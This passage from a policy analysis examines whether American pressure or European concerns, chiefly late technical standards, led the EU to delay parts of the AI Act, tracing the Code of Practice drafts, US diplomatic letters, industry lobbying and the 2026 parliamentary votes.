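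Between early July and late September, the Commission therefore seems to have moved back towards a delay. Virkkunen had already raised the possibility in June, so the Commission's position in July looks like the exception. Zenner described the Commission that summer as "heavily divided", with officials telling the press different things. This may explain some of the contradictions.

The call for evidence does not explain the change. It opened on 16 September, and by Volman's appearance six days later the Commission was reportedly already considering specific lengths for a pause. The 513 responses were also divided. Niestadt reports that several business groups wanted a later date for the high-risk rules, while campaigners and citizens opposed one. Small firms asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

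The delays to the standards explain more, because they gave the Commission less and less reason to hope that the original timetable would work. In April, the standards were expected in "2026", which could still have meant before August. On 23 September, the day after Volman spoke, the standards bodies told national officials that the first standards might not arrive until the last quarter of 2026. The emergency measures in October then confirmed that even a rushed process would probably miss the start date.

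The design of the delay also fits this explanation. If several standards arrived in April 2027, a two-month Commission review and six months' notice would put the start date for sensitive uses in December 2027, the latest date the Commission proposed. The Commission also wanted the duties to begin sooner if the standards were ready sooner. A fixed date would have been simpler if the standards had been only a pretext for giving Washington a delay.

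Late standards are a weaker explanation for the delay to the rules on AI in regulated products. Those rules were not due to apply until August 2027, so standards finished in late 2026 would have arrived at least seven months earlier. The shortage of certification bodies and the Commission's view that product makers need a longer transition give some reason for a delay. But the case for moving this date was still weaker, and European manufacturers had much to gain from the delay.

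None of this rules out American influence. The trade deal and Trump's tariff threat also fell between July and September, so the timing fits both explanations. In June, Bertuzzi had already mentioned both the late standards and "mounting pressure from the US government". On the day of the proposal, Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* named the US among the sources of pressure on the Commission.

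On 7 November, the Financial Times described a one-year grace period in a leaked draft. *Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the German outlet Table.Media, said three days later that the draft contained no change to the AI rules. If that were right, the Commission would have added the delay in the last nine days, but Table.Media may have seen only the companion bill on data.

### The "Washington effect"

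Even if the causes were European, the US may have influenced them without making any demands. Scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for the adoption of EU rules by companies and governments elsewhere. In summer 2025 Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, asked whether a "Washington effect" was now working in the opposite direction. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI safety order and told agencies to avoid rules that might slow innovation. European leaders who feared falling behind the US were calling for a pause to the AI Act.

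Some of the Europeans who wanted a delay cited global competition. At the Berlin summit, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that the US and China were leading the AI race and that Europe "cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate" (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). The business leaders also wrote about global competition.

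But this is mostly evidence of concern about America's lead in AI, a concern that predates Trump's deregulation. Draghi published his report while Joe Biden's AI safety order was still in force. Le Hénanff also named China, which has binding AI rules of its own, so she cannot have been thinking only of deregulation. Trump's policies may well have made European governments more anxious, but nobody has shown how much.

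Bologa's own examples point to practical problems at least as much as to American policy. She describes Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, as the first EU leader to call for a pause, and he complained that the rules were "confusing" without common standards. She also thought the most likely outcome was a one-to-two-year delay that included the rules for general-purpose models. But those rules began to apply on time, even though they cover the part of the market where American competition is strongest.

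*The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, rejects the "Washington effect" and calls the AI changes "calibration, not capitulation". It argues that they look like housekeeping, since strict enforcement was never going to start overnight while standards and guidance were unfinished and national authorities still had to hire staff. This is a fair description of the delay for sensitive uses. But it only covers what the Commission proposed, and even a modest change could have been a response to US pressure.

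If the "Washington effect" led European governments to loosen their rules to compete with a less regulated America, the US influenced them by example. That is a much weaker claim than the one campaigners usually make, that the Trump administration pressured the EU into a delay it did not want.

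## What Washington asked for and what it got

If American pressure drove the changes, the EU should have given way on the points that mattered most to Washington, rather than mainly where Europeans wanted the same thing, as we would expect if the causes were European. The Code of Practice is the clearest test, because the US government objected in writing while the drafters could still change it.

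### The third draft and the lawmakers' warning

Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published in March, proposed two commitments for every maker of general-purpose models and sixteen more for makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful models, which could do harm across society.

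On 25 March, current and former members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that the draft presented compulsory duties as voluntary. They called this reinterpretation of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic". Fortune published the letter and traced the change across the drafts. In the first draft, companies had to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second referred instead to large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights onto a list that companies could choose to consider. A company could therefore have followed the code without testing whether its model helped people interfere in elections.

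Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, told Fortune that he thought there was "pressure coming from the United States" and that concessions would never satisfy Trump. He offered no evidence that the pressure had changed the draft. American companies were lobbying, though. In February, Meta's Joel Kaplan had called the code "unworkable and infeasible", and a Google executive had objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing.

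The companies also had better access than most participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model makers, including 15 American companies, attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that other participants could do little in their workshops except use emojis to vote for questions. The Commission denied favouring anyone.

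### The American letter

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to say that the EU should not adopt the code in its current form. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) revealed the letter on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reports that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered EU officials the help of American technical experts. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

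Four days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* that the administration had made a *démarche*, a formal diplomatic request. It asked the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act or, failing that, to revise the code to make it more flexible and less prescriptive, follow the Act more closely, protect trade secrets better and explain how the code related to EU copyright law.

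This is the most direct evidence that Washington wanted a delay. It also counts against the purely European account, because the request came about six weeks before EU ministers discussed stopping the clock. But the next rules due to start, in August 2025, were those for general-purpose models, and the specific changes the administration is known to have requested all concerned the code for those models. The high-risk rules were more than a year away. If the US had particular rules in mind, they were probably the general-purpose ones, which the EU did not delay.

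### From the third draft to the final code

Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported the Commission's first response to the letter. The code came out on 10 July, ten weeks after its May deadline. An AI Office official told Kroet, in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations, but did not say who had made them. The American letter may have added to the delay, but the code still appeared before the rules took effect on 2 August.

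Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the code, compares the final text with the third draft. The sixteen commitments on systemic risk became ten, mostly because the drafters merged them. Other changes affected what companies had to do:

| Subject | Third draft | Final code | Compared with the US requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Meet a fixed security level | Set and justify an appropriate goal | More flexible, as requested |
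| Publishing summaries of safety reports | Expected for each model | Not needed for models as safe as earlier ones | Less prescriptive, as requested |
| Trade secrets | Less emphasis | Explicit protection when sharing extra information with firms that build on a model | As requested |
| Copyright | Often "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" | Firm commitments | Stricter |
| Keeping technical documents | One year after the model's retirement | At least ten years after its release | Stricter |
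| Keeping records of serious incidents | Three years | Five years | Stricter |

The first change was probably the largest concession. The third draft used a benchmark from the research organisation RAND for the security needed to keep well-resourced criminal groups and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. In the final code, that benchmark is only an optional reference.

The drafters conceded less on the two points Google had singled out. They tightened the copyright chapter and kept a requirement for independent outside testing, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter still went far beyond what the industry was doing.

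The lawmakers got part of what they wanted. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to list the systemic risks their model could pose, analyse them and identify which ones it does pose. Companies must also always assess a fixed set of risks. This is stricter than a list of optional topics, though it leaves companies some discretion. Benifei told IAPP that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model makers had also won "important concessions".

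He and four other members of Parliament still complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They said that most model makers had reportedly received the full final draft, but that nobody had consulted Parliament about the changes.

The final code therefore meets several of the American requests, at least in part. But the companies had made much the same complaints. Meta and CCIA Europe both said the code went beyond the Act, and CCIA Europe also called it too prescriptive. It is unclear from this overlap whether the drafters were responding to the administration or to the companies. The drafters also met representatives of EU governments, whose requests are harder to trace.

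In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) suggest how pressure from Washington and from US companies may have worked together. They argue that some people in the EU had come to judge the code's success by how many large American companies signed it, partly to calm relations with Washington. That made a threat not to sign more powerful. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, so he may have known how his colleagues were thinking, but the article is an opinion piece and names no official who reasoned this way. If the argument is right, Trump's hostility helped the companies win concessions on the code even where the administration had not asked for a specific clause.

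### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In a statement reported by Euronews (2025), Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

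In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than earlier ones, but that Google still had concerns. The White House was less satisfied. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said on 30 July that American companies were being forced to sign to reach the European market. Meta's refusal to sign shows that "forced" was an exaggeration, but Kratsios's complaint suggests that the administration did not see the final code as a victory.

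### The omnibus

The table below compares the main requests for changes to the AI Act with what happened. "None known" means no request from that group has become public.

| Request | US government | US technology companies | European companies | EU governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules | Yes, by pausing the whole Act | Yes | Yes | Several | Granted for 12 or 16 months |
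| Fix the new start dates | None known | Yes | Some wanted dates tied to standards | Yes | Granted |
| Delay the GPAI rules | Yes, by pausing the whole Act | Yes | Yes | Czechia | Refused |
| End registration of systems judged not high-risk | None known | Yes | Telecoms companies | Council opposed it | Refused, but with a shorter form |
| Allow 12 months' grace for marking AI output | None known | Yes | Unclear | Council backed six months | Four months, for existing systems only |
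| Lift firms' AI literacy duty | None known | Yes | Telecoms companies | Council broadly agreed | Weaker duty kept |
| Take machinery out of the Act's direct scope | None known | None known | Yes | Unclear | Granted, with equivalent rules to follow |

The US government's only known request about the Act's timetable was the broad one from April. It matches the delay to the high-risk rules, but so do requests from nearly everyone else in the table. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, called the extension a "long-standing demand" of European start-ups.

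American technology companies made more detailed requests. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, used its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026) to ask for the fixed start dates that Parliament and the Council later adopted.

The match is less impressive than it looks because CCIA Europe took the dates from the Commission's own proposal, which set them as the latest possible start dates. Several governments also wanted certainty. Denmark and Ireland backed fixed dates in their written comments in February, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). European businesses were less united. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to the standards, while telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready.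 The American lobby group got the fixed dates it preferred, but EU governments had their own reasons for choosing them.

CCIA Europe lost on other points. It had asked for a one-year grace period for marking AI output, for both new and existing systems. In April 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and 14 other associations also asked for more time in *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026). A month later the negotiators agreed on less time than the Commission had offered. CCIA Europe also wanted lighter paperwork for firms of every size, but the legislators extended it only to firms somewhat larger than those already eligible.

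The legislators restored the registration duty after data protection authorities, doctors and campaign groups objected to its removal. Parliament's committees and the Council also insisted that companies use sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary, a condition the Commission had proposed to loosen. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum" and complained of "minimal improvements" to the Act. Lobbyists have an incentive to sound disappointed because they will soon ask for more, but the refused requests support the complaint.

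The rules for general-purpose models are the most revealing case because they affect American AI developers most directly. The EU could hardly have changed the law between April and August 2025, so it is not surprising that the rules took effect on time. But in November the Commission could have proposed suspending them or postponing its power to fine companies, which begins in August 2026, and it did neither.

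The late standards explain the proposed delay better than American pressure does. Makers of general-purpose models had a finished code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. The Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems, even though Washington's known requests for specific changes concerned general-purpose models.

### The votes in Parliament

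On 18 March 2026, the European Parliament's two lead committees backed the delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the late standards as the reason. The full Parliament then approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

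It is hard to see how Washington could have compelled so many members, from parties with very different views of Trump. Some wanted to loosen the Act further for their own reasons. The ECR Group, one of Parliament's conservative groups, argued in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* that the compromise still did too little for European competitiveness. Members also used the bill to ban "nudifier" systems, a ban Washington is not known to have requested.

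The votes show that the proposal had broad support, but they cannot show why the Commission made it. By March the members could either delay the high-risk rules or let them begin in August without standards, so a member who thought the Commission had given in to Trump might still have preferred the delay.

Support also fell between the committee vote and the final vote. The committees approved the deal with the Council by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The final text still passed easily on 16 June, but 174 members, more than a quarter of those voting, abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes growing divisions, with the right-wing Patriots for Europe refusing to support the compromise and many French liberals and socialists abstaining.

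### The laws Washington attacked more openly

The administration criticised the Digital Services Act and the DMA more often than the AI Act, and openly tied them to tariffs. The Commission still fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under the DMA the same week that the letter on the code became public. Volpicelli and colleagues reported that a White House spokesman called the fines "economic extortion". In September Andrew Puzder, the new American ambassador to the EU, said that the EU might have to change its digital rules to "maintain good relations", according to heise online's *Trump's EU ambassador demands change to EU rules*.

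The Commission kept enforcing its rules that autumn. By late November it had fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case and opened DMA investigations involving Amazon and Microsoft (Corlin, 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*).

On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels. Lutnick offered to cut the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU applied its digital rules in a more "balanced" way. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

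Washington made its most explicit threats over the two platform laws and won no public concession on them in 2025. That counts against the idea that the EU gives way whenever the US pushes hard enough. But yielding on the AI Act may have been easier, because postponing rules that have not started is less embarrassing than dropping a case against Google, especially when European governments want the postponement too. The EU's refusal on the platform laws also may not have been final, since Greer said in April 2026 that he was discussing the DMA with the Commission.

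Virkkunen outlined the omnibus to Lutnick and Greer during the November visit, according to a Commission summary reported by PYMNTS. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* mentions the steel tariffs and the "balanced approach" but not the omnibus. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from a European foreign policy think tank, claims that Lutnick dismissed the proposal outright. But it quotes no such remark, and it wrongly describes the omnibus as delaying the duties for general-purpose systems. None of these accounts describes an American official welcoming the delay or taking credit for it.

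If the Commission had traded the delay for better terms, Lutnick would probably have acknowledged the concession or offered something in return. He did neither in public, and the steel tariffs stayed at 50%. The ECFR commentary offers another explanation, that Brussels softened its rules in the hope of pleasing Washington, which then asked for more. Lutnick's response cannot rule out this explanation, since it doesn't require a deal. But if so, the Commission chose an odd concession, because the administration's known requests for specific changes had concerned general-purpose models and online platforms rather than hiring software or medical devices.
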